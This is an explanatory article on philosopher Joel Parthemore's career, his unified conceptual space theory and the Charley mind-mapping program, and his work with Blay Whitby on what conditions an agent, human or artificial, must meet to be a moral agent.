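# Joel Parthemore: Work on Concepts, Consciousness and Moral Agency

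## Who is Joel Parthemore, and what led to the work with Blay Whitby?

Joel Parthemore is a philosopher and cognitive scientist who writes about concepts, consciousness and moral responsibility. Parthemore earned a doctorate at the University of Sussex in England in 2011 and later worked in Sweden, at Lund and then at Skövde. In a series of papers, Parthemore and Blay Whitby, a Sussex academic who works on the ethics of computing, ask what any agent would need for others to rightly hold it responsible for its actions. They conclude that no existing artefact, such as a robot or a program, qualifies, though they think an artificial moral agent is possible in principle. If they are right, people bear all the blame for what today's machines do.

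In *When is any agent a moral agent?*, Parthemore and Whitby (2013) use "moral agent" to mean an agent whom others can appropriately hold responsible for her actions and their consequences. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it can be held responsible for anything. Most people would call a newborn baby a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.

Parthemore and Whitby use the word "patient" somewhat broadly. In a paper that Müller (2023) published in *Proceedings of the AISB Convention 2023*, from a British artificial intelligence society's meeting, they apply it to anything toward which moral agents have responsibilities. This includes some present-day robots, if they look and behave enough like a person or an animal to invite the comparison. The philosopher John Basl uses the word more narrowly in *The Machine Question*, the proceedings of a 2012 symposium,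 edited by Gunkel, Bryson and Torrance (2012). He holds that a patient must have a welfare of its own, and that current machines lack the capacities that would restrict how people may treat them. The narrower sense is clearer. It may be wrong to kick a robot dog even if the robot has no interest in being left alone, and the broader sense makes it harder to tell whether a robot has such an interest or people merely have responsibilities toward it.

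### Sussex

Parthemore was an undergraduate at Sussex in the early 1980s. The evidence is two passing remarks in Parthemore's solo paper in the 2023 AISB proceedings. In one, Parthemore recalls reading at the time about supposed "partial" passes of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The other is about functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, so that physically different systems could have the same one.

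The Sussex functionalists, as Parthemore describes them, fiercely opposed behaviourism, the school of psychology that excluded the mind's inner workings from science. They thought this hidden structure mattered because a wrong guess about it distorts how one interprets what one can measure. They also rejected the idea that a mind needs some special essence. They considered an artefact effectively intelligent if it could deal with people in every relevant way as an intelligent human does, and keep doing so over time. In their view, several kinds of mechanism might support a mind, but many others could not.

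In their papers, Parthemore and Whitby set requirements for how a moral agent works and how it lives. They do not reject an artificial agent merely because of what it is made of, and someone who learned about artificial intelligence in that school, as Parthemore did, has no reason to.

Parthemore's remarks don't make clear whether the Sussex years ended in a degree, and there is almost no record of the two decades that followed. The next firm date is 2007, when Parthemore and Ron Chrisley, a Sussex specialist in machine consciousness, published *Robotic Specification of the Non-Conceptual Content of Visual Experience*. Non-conceptual content is the part of an experience that a person can have without possessing concepts for it. For example, a person can see a precise shade of red without having a concept that distinguishes it from neighbouring shades. AAAI, the main American society for artificial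 intelligence research, lists the paper in its autumn 2007 symposium series. According to the bibliography site Researchr, it came directly after a paper on robot self-consciousness by Antonio Chella and Salvatore Gaglio. Chella was at Parthemore's doctoral defence four years later.

Parthemore's first known publication was in machine consciousness, the research field that asks whether and how an artefact could be conscious. A call for papers on the site Conscious Robots, *Machine Consciousness 2011*, describes the field's aim as creating artefacts that "have, or model" characteristics such as self-awareness, emotion and imagination. Having and modelling are very different aims, and Parthemore and Whitby would later complain that researchers conflated them. Sussex was a good place to follow the field. Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance, at its Centre for Research in Cognitive Science, reported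 a "spate" of international workshops and a fast-growing field in *Next-generation approaches to machine consciousness*.

Parthemore earned a DPhil, Sussex's name for a PhD, in informatics with the 219-page thesis *Concepts enacted* (2011). According to Lund University's library entry, Parthemore defended it at Sussex on 16 March 2011, with Chella, of the University of Palermo, as the outside examiner, or "opponent" in Swedish usage. Chella, an expert on conscious robots, was a natural choice, even though the thesis is mainly about concepts and includes only one computer program, a simple application of the theory.

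Parthemore treats a concept as a unit of structured thought or, equally, as the ability to think in that structured way. In *Conceptual change and development on multiple time scales* (2014), Parthemore explains that thought is structured in that the same concept can serve in many different thoughts, and a limited stock of concepts can be combined into an unlimited number of thoughts. Parthemore's thesis extends the work of Peter Gärdenfors, who pictures concepts as regions in a geometric space. The 2007 work with Chrisley also contributed to this account, since Parthemore cites it in 2014 for a similar list of the conditions something must meet to count as a concept.

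"Enacted" in the title refers to enactivism, the view that mind arises in the interaction between a living agent and its environment, not in the brain alone. In Parthemore's version, this interaction produces both the agent and the environment, as the agent experiences them, and one cannot trace either back to a time before it.

Enactivism does not fit easily with the functionalism of Parthemore's undergraduate years. Functionalists hold that a mind can run on any suitable machinery, while enactivists tend to tie mind closely to life. Parthemore responds by treating life itself as a matter of organisation. In *The Machine Question*, Parthemore and Whitby say that a moral agent must be alive but need be neither biological in the familiar sense nor a product of evolution. Whether this reconciles the two traditions is debatable, but it explains how Parthemore can insist that moral agents be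 living things and still allow that they could be artificial.

Who supervised the thesis matters to the history of the collaboration, and the thesis's acknowledgements are the place to check. Chrisley is the obvious guess from the 2007 paper, but nothing in the publications excludes Whitby.

### Lund, Eindhoven and Skövde

By July 2012 Parthemore was listing the Centre for Cognitive Semiotics at Lund as his affiliation on papers. Cognitive semiotics studies meaning by combining the tools of linguistics, cognitive science and semiotics, the theory of signs. The centre was a fixed-term research programme that ran from 2008 to 2015. In a final report on it, Sonesson says its main question was what is specifically human about making meaning. Gärdenfors also worked at Lund, which may help to explain the move, although Parthemore's post was in the semiotics programme.

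Lund University's staff profile, *Joel Parthemore (Former)*, lists 14 publications, the latest from 2015. The programme ended that year. Most likely it funded Parthemore's post and the post ended with it, but Parthemore's job title and exact dates at Lund are unclear.

Parthemore's years at Lund influenced his work with Whitby. Jordan Zlatev, a semiotician at Lund, had proposed a hierarchy of meaning that rises from life to consciousness, sign use and language, with each level depending on the one below. Parthemore and Whitby based their list of requirements for moral agency on this hierarchy, adding some levels and leaving out language.

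During this period, Parthemore also worked on astrobiology, the study of possible life elsewhere in the universe. He edited *The History and Philosophy of Astrobiology* (2013) with David Dunér, Erik Persson and Gustav Holmberg, aiming to establish the history and the philosophy of astrobiology as research fields in their own right. The contributors approach the subject through language, ethics, culture and the theory of knowledge as well as its history. Parthemore's own chapter, *The 'final frontier' as metaphor for mind* (2013), is about opportunities to rethink what it means to be human, and its keywords list concepts and cognition before astrobiology.

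The volume is less of a detour than it seems. Astrobiologists need an account of life that doesn't simply describe the life we know, and so does anyone in machine ethics who says that a moral agent must be alive. In their 2012 paper, Parthemore and Whitby quote the philosopher Evan Thompson, who wants a way of characterising life that would work both for other planets and for things that people might one day synthesise.

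Less is known about Parthemore's career after 2015. Lund University's *Past Seminars Recent* lists a talk by Parthemore on 19 January 2018, as a visitor from the technical university in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands. Whether that was a job or a shorter stay is unclear. The University of Skövde's staff page, *Joel Parthemore*, lists ten publications from 2017 to 2023, including a chapter in a 2019 book on conceptual spaces, a 2021 editorial in a journal on computing and emotion, and a 2023 article in *Philosophical Psychology*. These dates don't show when the connection with Skövde began, since a staff page can include work done elsewhere. The connection is confirmed for April 2023, when Parthemore contributed two papers to the AISB convention in Swansea, one of them a sceptical look at ChatGPT, and signed both as guest researcher at Skövde. No post or publication after that year is established.

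### The route to Whitby

Parthemore and Whitby probably met at the University of Sussex, though this is inferred from their affiliations and publications rather than from anything either has said. Parthemore finished a doctorate in informatics there in 2011. Whitby was publishing in the university's own series of cognitive science papers by 2003, and in 2012 he gave his address as its Centre for Research in Cognitive Sciences, where Chrisley also worked.

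By then, Whitby had long doubted popular ideas about intelligent machines. In a 1996 chapter titled *The Turing Test: AI's Biggest Blind Alley?*, he argued that Turing meant the imitation game to show how much human attitudes matter when people talk about thinking machines, and never offered it as a working definition of intelligence. (Whitby later judged a 2012 contest based on the game, and told Parthemore that he had mistaken the human player for the machine.) In the 2003 paper, he complained that people keep redefining intelligence as whatever machines have not yet managed.

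Whitby moved closer to ethics in a 2008 article that called for action on the abuse of computers and robots. Research had found that people can become very abusive toward these machines, particularly ones that seem human-like. Whitby asked whether it is acceptable to treat such an artefact in ways that would be wrong if the victim were human, and how much of this others should tolerate before they censure the abuser. In 2012 he was also drafting a policy document for the British Computer Society against using computers as an excuse for human failings.

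The third Sussex figure is Steve Torrance, who co-wrote the machine consciousness survey. According to the call for papers on Conscious Robots, Torrance, Chrisley and Rob Clowes chaired a symposium on the subject at the University of York, during a convention that opened on 4 April 2011, less than three weeks after Parthemore's defence. It is not clear whether Parthemore or Whitby attended, but their 2012 paper opens with a quotation from Torrance's York contribution and cites five York papers in all. They also remark that researchers at "a recent conference on machine consciousness" claimed far more aloud than they were willing to put in writing. They don't name the conference, but the remark sounds as if it came from someone who was there.

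Parthemore and Whitby wrote the 2012 paper for *The Machine Question*, a symposium in Birmingham on the moral standing of machines, which was part of a congress held from 2 to 6 July in honour of Turing. Torrance organised the symposium with David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University and Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath. The editors put Parthemore and Whitby's paper first in the proceedings. The two were therefore working in a circle that Torrance did much to organise, though this doesn't prove that he brought them together.

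The Birmingham paper also helps to date the start of the partnership. Parthemore and Whitby present it as the sequel to a journal article that was then in press and due in December 2012. They must have been writing together by the first half of that year, at most sixteen months after the doctorate and quite possibly before it. The article came out in 2013 instead. Lund's library lists it as *When is any agent a moral agent?*, the title Parthemore and Whitby used in 2012, but the publisher printed it as *What Makes Any Agent a Moral Agent?* (Parthemore and Whitby, 2013). Crossref has counted a modest 28 works that cite it. The Birmingham paper later appeared in the same journal, the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, as *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artifacts* (Parthemore and Whitby, 2014).

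These papers seem to combine ideas that each had developed separately. The theory of concepts they use to describe a moral agent's mind is clearly Parthemore's. Whitby's earlier work had already expressed distrust of pass-or-fail tests, worry about people who mistreat robots and a refusal to let anyone blame a computer. The two were still writing together in 2023, when Whitby was a visiting lecturer at Sussex. In their paper for that year's Swansea convention, they turn part of the argument around, saying that people have asked artificial agents to be incapable of moral mistakes while judging themselves far too leniently.

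## What is Parthemore's theory of concepts?

### Representation or ability

Parthemore begins the thesis by complaining that cognitive scientists seldom say which theory of concepts their work relies on, let alone defend it. Most of the competing theories take one of two views. Some philosophers think a concept is a mental representation, so that to have the concept DOG is to have something in the mind that stands for dogs. (By convention, capitals mark the concept rather than the animal.) Others think a concept is an ability, such as telling dogs from cats and knowing how to behave around them, and see no need for a mental representation. Parthemore concludes that a theory of concepts needs both accounts.

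Parthemore gives the reason most clearly in *From a Sensorimotor to a Sensorimotor++ Account of Embodied Conceptual Cognition* (2014), where he points out that people mostly use concepts without thinking about them. A walker who steps around a sleeping dog is exercising a skill. If she later wonders whether a wolf counts as a dog, she is thinking about the concept itself, which then looks like a representation. Parthemore thinks people switch between these two views all the time and cannot merge them, because they would have to step outside their own concepts to do so. Theorists have the same trouble, since they can only describe unreflective use by reflecting on it, which makes the concept look like a representation again.

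A defender of the ability view can reasonably reply that when a cyclist thinks about how she balances, she forms a representation of a skill, but the skill doesn't become a representation. Parthemore's argument shows that people need two ways of describing concepts, but not that concepts are both abilities and representations. Parthemore may not mind, since he is a pragmatist who doubts that such questions have a single right answer.

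According to the thesis, researchers often neglect this difference between using a concept and reflecting on it, as well as the difference between a person's private concept and the public one that a group shares. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that people who share a concept must have exactly the same one. Parthemore sides with the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who held that two people understand each other well enough if they agree on the most conspicuous features of, say, a walrus. In the paper on conceptual change, Parthemore describes concepts at the level of the individual, the group, the whole society and the words of a language.

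In his thesis, Parthemore also distinguishes realist from anti-realist approaches. A realist about concepts thinks the world is already divided into kinds, such as gold and water, and that concepts track those divisions. An anti-realist thinks the divisions depend at least partly on the people who draw them. Parthemore leans toward anti-realism, though he doesn't think his theory necessarily depends on it.

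### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

Parthemore builds on Gärdenfors's theory because he thinks it can connect the rival accounts. The theory's standard example is colour. To specify a colour, one must give its hue, saturation and brightness. Gärdenfors calls these dimensions integral, meaning that one cannot specify any of them without specifying the others. Together they define a space in which every colour is a point, and the distance between two points measures how different the colours are.

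The next ingredient is the prototype, or best example of a category, an idea that Gärdenfors takes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. Each colour concept has a prototype somewhere in the space, such as a typical red or a typical orange. Every other point belongs to whichever prototype is nearest. Mathematicians call the resulting division a Voronoi tessellation. In symbols, a point x falls under the concept with prototype p if, for every other prototype q,

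d(x, p) ≤ d(x, q)

where d is distance. In a flat space with two dimensions, the distance between (x₁, x₂) and (p₁, p₂) is √((x₁ − p₁)² + (x₂ − p₂)²).

In an example with invented numbers, one prototype is at (2, 2) and another is at (8, 2). The point (4, 6) is √20 (about 4.5) from the first and √32 (about 5.7) from the second, so it falls under the first. The boundary is the vertical line halfway between the prototypes, where the first coordinate is 5.

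With ordinary distances like these, the rule always produces convex regions, meaning that everything on the straight line between two points in a region is also in that region. Any shade between two reds is therefore also red. Gärdenfors thinks most concepts are convex, but not all. GENTILE, meaning anyone who is not a Jew, covers everything outside a region, so it has no typical example at its centre.

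Gärdenfors meant his theory as a framework for others to build on. He admitted that computer scientists would ridicule him for not supplying algorithms, and Parthemore tries to fill that gap.

### One space for everything

Gärdenfors describes many separate conceptual spaces, for colours, musical tones, actions and so on. Parthemore's unified conceptual space theory joins all of an agent's spaces into one "space of spaces" with three axes: generality, abstraction and alternatives. In their 2012 paper, Parthemore and Whitby propose using this space to map an agent's morality, with the concept LIE as a worked example.

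The axis of generality runs from broad categories to particular cases. For example, a lie is a kind of moral action, cheating on one's taxes is a kind of lie, and cheating on one's 2012 income taxes is even more specific.

The axis of abstraction runs from the concrete and physical to thoughts about thoughts. Parthemore and Whitby place the concept LIE above a mask, which literally presents a false face, and below a lie told to cover another lie, or a lie about lying.

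Moving along the axis of alternatives means changing the value of one or more integral dimensions. For LIE, these include the choice of words, how much important information the speaker leaves out and how much false information she adds. Varying the last two produces what the philosopher Sissela Bok calls lies of omission and lies of commission. A tax cheat could tell either kind, by hiding cash income or by inventing expenses, so this axis has to be separate from generality.

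Parthemore (2015) states the theory most fully in *Specification of the unified conceptual space, for purposes of empirical investigation*. An agent's conceptual space starts with a minimal, innate division into objects, actions or events, and properties. It then grows as the agent adds a point at the end of an axis or inserts one between two existing points. Someone who knows only that Kali is a mammal may learn that Kali is a cat, which puts CAT between KALI and MAMMAL. On the axis of alternatives, the same person might put a cavapoo between a spaniel and a poodle.

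Concepts also have links to distant parts of the space. Some have components. For example, pitching a ball involves grasping it, taking aim and releasing it, and the grasp must come before the release. All concepts have parameters, which are the integral dimensions that describe them, and a context of things that usually go with them. Flying usually goes with birds, for example, although OSTRICH overrides that association.

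Parthemore says that every point on the axis of abstraction concerns the same target, but part of the LIE example fits this badly. The CAT example fits well, because the axis runs from a cat as someone experiences it, through the cat as a biological entity, to the person's concept of her own concept of a cat. But a lie to cover a lie is a second lie, with its own words and perhaps its own victim. It looks more like a specific kind of lie, which would put it on the axis of generality. A mask is also a different thing from a lie.

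A larger gap is that Parthemore's specification has rules for adding points to the unified space but no general formula for the distance between them. Gärdenfors's theory gets its precision from distance, and a domain such as colour has measurable dimensions. Parthemore's specification doesn't settle how far LIE is from MASK, or whether it is closer to CHEATING ON YOUR TAXES. Without such a formula, the unified space is closer to a detailed system for classifying concepts than to a geometry.

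### A program called Charley

For his thesis, Parthemore turned the theory into Charley, a mind-mapping program for laying out ideas and their connections on a screen. Ordinary mind-mapping programs let users draw labelled nodes and link them however they like, whereas Charley's users start with a nearly undivided space and split it into Voronoi regions. A dot in each region marks its prototype and opens a more specific level underneath. Users can also link regions that lie far apart. The hope is that seeing how they have organised a subject will help people examine and revise it.

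Charley implements only part of the theory. Parthemore (2015) explains that users can move freely only along the axis of generality. The axis of alternatives is limited to the two dimensions of the screen, and the axis of abstraction is missing. A user could therefore draw LIE with its neighbours and subtypes, but could not place a lie about lying on the axis of abstraction, where it belongs in the theory.

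Parthemore planned two pilot studies with his Lund colleagues Zlatev and Daniel Barratt, a psychologist. Each participant would make three mind maps, of an object, an action and a property, using Charley, a conventional program or pen and paper. Some would get standard instructions and others almost none. Participants would work alone in one study, while a camera tracked their eye movements, and in small groups in the other. If Charley's users needed less instruction, finished faster, produced maps that others found easier to read and enjoyed the task more, Parthemore would count this as indirect evidence for the theory, and he would count the opposite results against it.

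No results from either study appear to have been published. They would have been hard to interpret, because the quality of the interface could have made the results good or bad whether or not the theory was correct. Parthemore said that the program needed rewriting first. The missing axis is a more basic problem, since even a clear success would have left a third of the structure untested.

### Concepts and experience

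In *Representations reclaimed* (2010), Parthemore and Anthony Morse argue that concepts and experience emerge together, each helping to produce the other. They compare the problem to the chicken and the egg, because most concepts need experience to give rise to them and most experience needs concepts to give it structure. So they think it is incomplete to say that people first have experiences and then form concepts from them.

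They also use this account to soften the dispute over representation. They place mental content on a continuum, from content tied closely to sensing and moving in a particular situation, such as the feel of a cup's handle, to content that works like a symbol and means much the same in any context. If they are right, it is a mistake to insist that all thought is representation or that none is.

To explain how a circle of this kind starts, Parthemore (2014) proposes in *The Case for Protoconcepts* that people are born with a few "protoconcepts", which predispose them to divide the world into things like objects, events and properties. They are not concepts, because they are too few to combine productively, too general to revise and not under the agent's control. Parthemore also thinks experience always contains something non-conceptual. He says a person waking from anaesthesia may, for a few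 moments, see without making out any shapes.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez presents a difficulty for the circle. He argues that people's colour concepts depend on which colours they can tell apart, not the other way round. People can distinguish hundreds of thousands of colours, and it would be odd to credit them with a concept for each. Parthemore acknowledges the apparent conflict but doesn't resolve it. His view is more plausible as an account of how concepts and experience develop together over time than as a claim that each perceived difference depends on a matching concept.

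The circle fits Parthemore's enactivism, which locates concepts in the interaction between agent and environment. In *The Unified Conceptual Space Theory* (2013), Parthemore argues that even the distinction between self and world is conceptual. Agents cannot think without it, but it does not exist independently of how some observer divides things up.

### Why concepts never stop changing

Parthemore says that all concepts are changing all the time, though usually by tiny amounts. Most philosophers accept that concepts can change, but at the opposite extreme from Parthemore is Fodor, who did not. Fodor thought a concept counts as GOLD simply because it refers to gold, so an ancient Greek and a modern chemist have the same concept despite their very different beliefs about the metal.

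Parthemore argues that a concept has to apply in an unlimited number of contexts, each at least slightly different from any before, and that it must adapt to each. A concept would be useless if it changed too much, but it would no longer fit the world if it stopped changing. He thinks people overlook this change for much the same reason that they can miss a slow, continuous change in a scene in front of them.

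The weak step in Parthemore's argument is the inference that concepts change because they are applied in new contexts. A ruler can measure a thousand new objects without changing length. Parthemore needs to show that concepts are different, and his examples don't. PLANET meant something different after Copernicus, and an ancient Roman presumably didn't expect a cup to have a handle. Both cases are good evidence against Fodor, at least for anyone who thinks that beliefs help to make a concept what it is. But they only show that concepts change over long periods and at moments of discovery, so a concept could still go for long stretches without changing.

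The theory's latest version gives a more definite cause for change. *Conceptualization for intended action* (Kaipainen, Hautamäki and Parthemore, 2023) develops an earlier model by Kaipainen and Hautamäki. Kaipainen and colleagues say that agents choose the dimensions of a conceptual space one at a time, according to what they are trying to do, whereas Gärdenfors largely takes the dimensions as given.

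The model is a loop in which an agent with a goal turns her attention to a concept that may help. She estimates whether the concept is good enough as it stands or would be more useful if divided further. She acts, and depending on the result she keeps the concept, refines it or drops it. For example, she might divide things by colour, then the red ones by shape, then the red triangles by size, and so arrive at SMALLER RED TRIANGLE. Most of this happens without conscious thought. An infant who can already tell herself from others smiles at people, and some smile back, which gives her a useful distinction between people she can trust and people she is less sure of.

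Three considerations guide the choice of a new dimension. It should tell the agent something that her existing dimensions do not. It should have gaps at which to divide things: in 1965, the world's countries formed two clear groups by birth rate and child survival, but by 2017 the gap had largely closed. And each part should contain a reasonable share of the cases. Kaipainen and colleagues score each candidate dimension Q from 0 to 1 on each consideration and combine the scores:

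U(Q) = N(Q)^a × D(Q)^b × P(Q)^c

N, D and P are the scores for non-redundancy, distinctiveness and proportionality. The exponents, also from 0 to 1, are the weights the agent gives them, and a weight of 0 means that score has no effect on U. The agent picks the dimension with the highest U.

Suppose she wants to divide AFFLUENT CITIZENS. Current wealth is a poor choice because it nearly repeats what "affluent" already means. Age of wealth, or how long the family has had money, is a better choice. As an invented example, suppose current wealth scores 0.1 for non-redundancy and age of wealth scores 0.8, while all the other scores are 0.5 and all the weights are 1. Current wealth then gets 0.025 overall, and age of wealth gets 0.2.

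The formula for non-redundancy needs correcting. Kaipainen and colleagues define it as 1 minus the candidate's highest correlation with any other dimension, and say that the result always lies between 0 and 1. But correlations run from −1 to 1. If the only other dimension has a correlation of −0.9 with the candidate, the score is 1.9, although the two are almost perfectly redundant. Ignoring the minus sign would fix this. A harder problem, as they acknowledge, is that a concept can fail badly enough to make others fail too. They have no worked-out account of how much of the structure an agent should then discard.

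### Can anyone test it?

Parthemore has always presented the unified theory as easier to test than its rivals. In 2015 he said it made a series of specific, testable claims, including that every concept fits the three-axis scheme and belongs with objects, actions or events, or properties. In 2023, Kaipainen and colleagues conceded that conceptual spaces theory as a whole was not yet empirically testable in any version they knew of.

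The concession is closer to the truth, because Parthemore applies the 2015 claims to concepts as the theory defines them and accepts that some words may therefore not express concepts at all. If a critic found a word that fitted none of the three categories, Parthemore could reply that it didn't express a concept. The prediction that very young infants already divide the world in these ways is more promising, because developmental psychologists could show that it is false.

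Convexity is the one prediction with direct support. In 2010 Gerhard Jäger analysed colour terms from 110 languages and found that the categories they name tend to be convex, as Gärdenfors's theory implies. But Parthemore points out that most prototype theories imply this too. The finding therefore gives little reason to prefer Gärdenfors's theory to the others. Jäger wasn't testing the three axes, so his finding doesn't support them.

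The claim that concepts constantly change is bolder, and Kaipainen and colleagues accept that enough evidence of unchanging concepts would count strongly against their version of the theory. The usual proposed example of an unchanging concept is PI, but they reply that even PI changes as mathematicians learn more about numbers. Fodor would say that only beliefs about pi have changed. Parthemore thinks beliefs partly make up concepts, but if every new belief changes the concept, then constant change follows almost trivially from the fact that people keep learning.

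A useful test would have to measure concepts by something other than belief. Kaipainen and colleagues suggest experiments that prime people with similar or dissimilar contexts and then have them sort items. Researchers could repeat the sorting over weeks or months with the same people and items. If some concepts gave the same results every time, within measurement error, however much the contexts varied, that would be evidence against constant change. If the sorting shifted with the context and then returned to where it began, that wouldn't support the claim either, because it would suggest a stable concept put to different uses. Parthemore would need to find lasting drift and to say in advance how much to expect. He and his colleagues hold that most changes are too small to notice, so without a stated minimum they could explain away any failure to find drift.

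## What must an agent be like to be held morally responsible?

In *What Makes Any Agent a Moral Agent?* and its 2014 sequel, Parthemore and Whitby use this theory of concepts to describe the mind of a moral agent.

### Why artefacts are a red herring

Parthemore and Whitby ask when blame is appropriate, and they don't think it is enough to look at results. In their view, a moral agent must do the right thing for the right reasons and by the right means. A pool-cleaning robot that happens to nudge a drowning child to the surface deserves no praise, even though the outcome is wonderful.

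Parthemore and Whitby began by asking what an artefact would need to be a moral agent. In 2013 they called this question a useful way into the subject but a misleading one, and in 2014 they called it a red herring. Answering it requires knowing what any agent needs to be morally responsible, and that same standard can then be applied to a robot, a chimpanzee or a person.

This goes a little too far, because Parthemore and Whitby still give some weight to an agent's origins. They insist that an agent's values must be its own, not just criteria its designers chose. Parents and evolution shape human values too, but nobody wrote those values into a specification. Artefacts therefore face a difficulty that people mostly don't, so it is worth asking of them in particular whether their values are their own.

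### The five conditions

Parthemore and Whitby set out five conditions in layers, following the hierarchy of life, consciousness, sign use and language in Zlatev's *The semiotic hierarchy* (2009). They add a bottom layer for the agent's body and surroundings, which Zlatev had taken for granted. They also split consciousness into conceptual thought and full self-awareness, and leave out language.

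A moral agent must be **embedded** in a community, because moral reasoning is something that agents share. She must also be suitably **embodied**, so that she can carry out the actions for which others hold her responsible and show them why they should. A character in a computer simulation has surroundings and a body of a sort, but Parthemore and Whitby reply, again following Zlatev, that a model of a moral agent is not a moral agent. Similarly, a simulated storm gets nobody wet, but a simulated calculation is a real calculation, so they need to explain why moral thought is more like a storm than a calculation. A program can also do harm without limbs if it can move money between bank accounts.

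The agent must be **alive**. Here they rely on autopoiesis, a concept from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own parts, which keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. A living cell, for example, builds the molecules that run it and the membrane that encloses it. A car factory makes cars rather than its own parts, and people decide where it begins and ends. Maturana and Varela called such systems allopoietic.

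The definition concerns how a system works, whatever it is made of, so an artefact could in principle be alive. Parthemore and Whitby don't require a normal history either. They would accept Swamp Man, an imaginary duplicate of a person created by accident, but Zlatev would not.

Zlatev argues that a moral agent must be alive because things can go well or badly for a living system in its own right, and nothing could mean anything to a system without this. Parthemore and Whitby agree, and they trace all meaning back to the way a system preserves itself. This explains why sugar matters to a bacterium, but it is less helpful in explaining why a firefighter gives her life for a stranger. Parthemore and Whitby could reply that self-preservation is only where meaning starts. But if values can become so detached from survival, it is hard to see why a machine with lasting goals and no metabolism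 couldn't have values too.

**A sophisticated conceptual agent.** Parthemore and Whitby credit some animals with concepts, but a moral agent needs much more. She must have an explicit concept of morality and be able to move between principles and cases. If she knows that stealing is wrong, she must see that stealing bicycles is wrong. If she knows that it is wrong for someone to hurt her, she must see that it is wrong for her to hurt them. She must also generalise. In their notation, she has to get from the wrongness of w, x and y to the wrongness of Z, where

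w, x, y ⊂ Z

that is, where all three are kinds of Z. This step is inductive and can go astray, since lying to a friend, a customer and a court are all wrong and are all kinds of talking. For this reason, perhaps, they also want her to have at least an implicit concept of what a concept is. She has to be able to turn her attention from the things she is thinking about to the thoughts themselves, and judge those.

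Parthemore and Whitby think a moral agent must be **self-aware**, meaning that she has an explicit concept of herself as the one who thinks and acts. They think every conceptual agent has some implicit sense of itself, but a moral agent needs more than that. An agent with only the implicit sense might understand that somebody broke a promise, and that this was wrong, without grasping that she was the one who broke it.

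**A user of signs.** Finally, the agent must be able to give others evidence of her moral agency through a shared system of signs, though gestures or pictures are enough. This condition seems to confuse being responsible with being able to prove it. Someone who commits a crime and then loses all ability to communicate is still responsible for it. Parthemore and Whitby could reply that this person learned to be a moral agent by exchanging signs with others. But that would make the condition about her past, and they have said that an unusual history doesn't disqualify anyone.

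Zlatev (2018), in *Meaning making from life to language*, calls the original hierarchy too static and one-directional, and revises it. The new version has five levels, including a separate one for relations between subjects, and the borders between levels are softer. Higher levels now reshape the lower ones on which they rest. This does little to weaken Parthemore and Whitby's account. If an agent needs all five things, their order matters less, and Parthemore and Whitby already treated concepts and consciousness as depending on each other.

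### A map instead of a test

One proposed way to tell whether an agent meets these conditions is the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen and colleagues put forward in 2000. As Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, judges compare a person's and a machine's answers to moral questions, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which. Since judges might recognize a machine because it answers too well, Allen and colleagues also suggested a comparative version, in which the judges decide whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

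Parthemore and Whitby call any pass-or-fail test of moral agency grossly unethical, because people would draw too many unwarranted conclusions from a failure. They add that nobody has seriously proposed such a general test for humans. That is true, but people who decide whether to punish someone sometimes have to answer yes or no, and societies do draw sharp lines. In England, for example, a court can convict a child of ten but not a child of nine.

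In their 2023 paper, *Artefactual ethics as opportunity to rethink "natural" ethics* (AISB proceedings, ed. Müller, pp. 107–112), they raise further objections to the test. They say that it sets one standard for artefacts and another for people, and that it treats an artificial agent as complete when it leaves the factory, although human babies become moral agents only gradually. They also think the bar is too low, because a machine could pass without meaning anything by its answers, and too high, because the test assumes that a machine should never make a moral mistake.

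The complaint that the test sets the bar too high rests on a doubtful reading of it. In a footnote, Parthemore and Whitby describe the test as a count of how often an agent makes the right decision. In the version Aharoni and colleagues describe, a machine only has to match a person, so it can make all the mistakes people make.

Parthemore and Whitby also thought that no existing artefact could pass the test. Aharoni and colleagues tried it with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before the Swansea convention. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why some act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the researchers had picked the other as the best of those written by philosophy undergraduates. Before the participants knew that a machine was involved, they rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost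 every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. Once told that a computer had written one passage in each pair, they identified it more often than chance would predict.

So GPT-4 failed the original test but passed the comparative version, at least in this reduced form without conversation. That goes against the prediction, but it supports the complaint that the bar is too low, since writing a few good paragraphs about robbery is little reason to hold the writer responsible for anything. Some philosophers still defend the test. Bohn does so in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a further defence in 2025.

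Parthemore and Whitby propose mapping an agent's moral concepts, such as LIE, instead of using a test. The mapping would use Parthemore's unified conceptual space and its software. They would also look for three behaviours: the agent should derive principles from cases and apply principles to cases, adapt to new situations, and show surprise or frustration when others violate her moral expectations. They believe only an agent who meets all five conditions could behave this way.

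A map can show degrees of understanding, such as that an agent understands promises well and fairness badly. But Parthemore and Whitby don't say how much an agent must understand before others may hold her responsible. They also face the same problem as Allen and colleagues, because they would have to draw the map from what the agent says and does. A machine that had read enough ethics might produce an excellent map even if it understood little.

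### Who has to prove what?

Parthemore and Whitby believe the five conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They call the conditions "descriptive rather than stipulative". They don't define moral agents as living things, for example, but anyone who presents a lifeless moral agent has to explain why it still counts and why the word "moral" is not just a metaphor.

These two statements are compatible, since someone can believe that all moral agents are alive and still be open to a counterexample. But the second is much weaker than the first. It supports only a presumption that no machine of a certain kind could be responsible, and a good enough argument could overturn that presumption. There is now a serious attempt at such an argument against the condition that a moral agent must be conscious.

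### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

According to Parthemore and Whitby, concepts require some level of consciousness, and consciousness requires some conceptual structure. If this is right, an unconscious machine has no concept of right and wrong or of itself, so it fails at least two of the conditions.

To support the claim that concepts need consciousness, they observe that people take conscious thought to be structured, with parts that an agent can recombine at will. But this is a reason to think that consciousness needs concepts, not the reverse.

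Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent doesn't need phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like from the inside. Semler agrees that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which a mental state has if the agent can use its content in memory and reasoning. But Semler thinks an agent could have this and everything else that moral agency requires without feeling anything.

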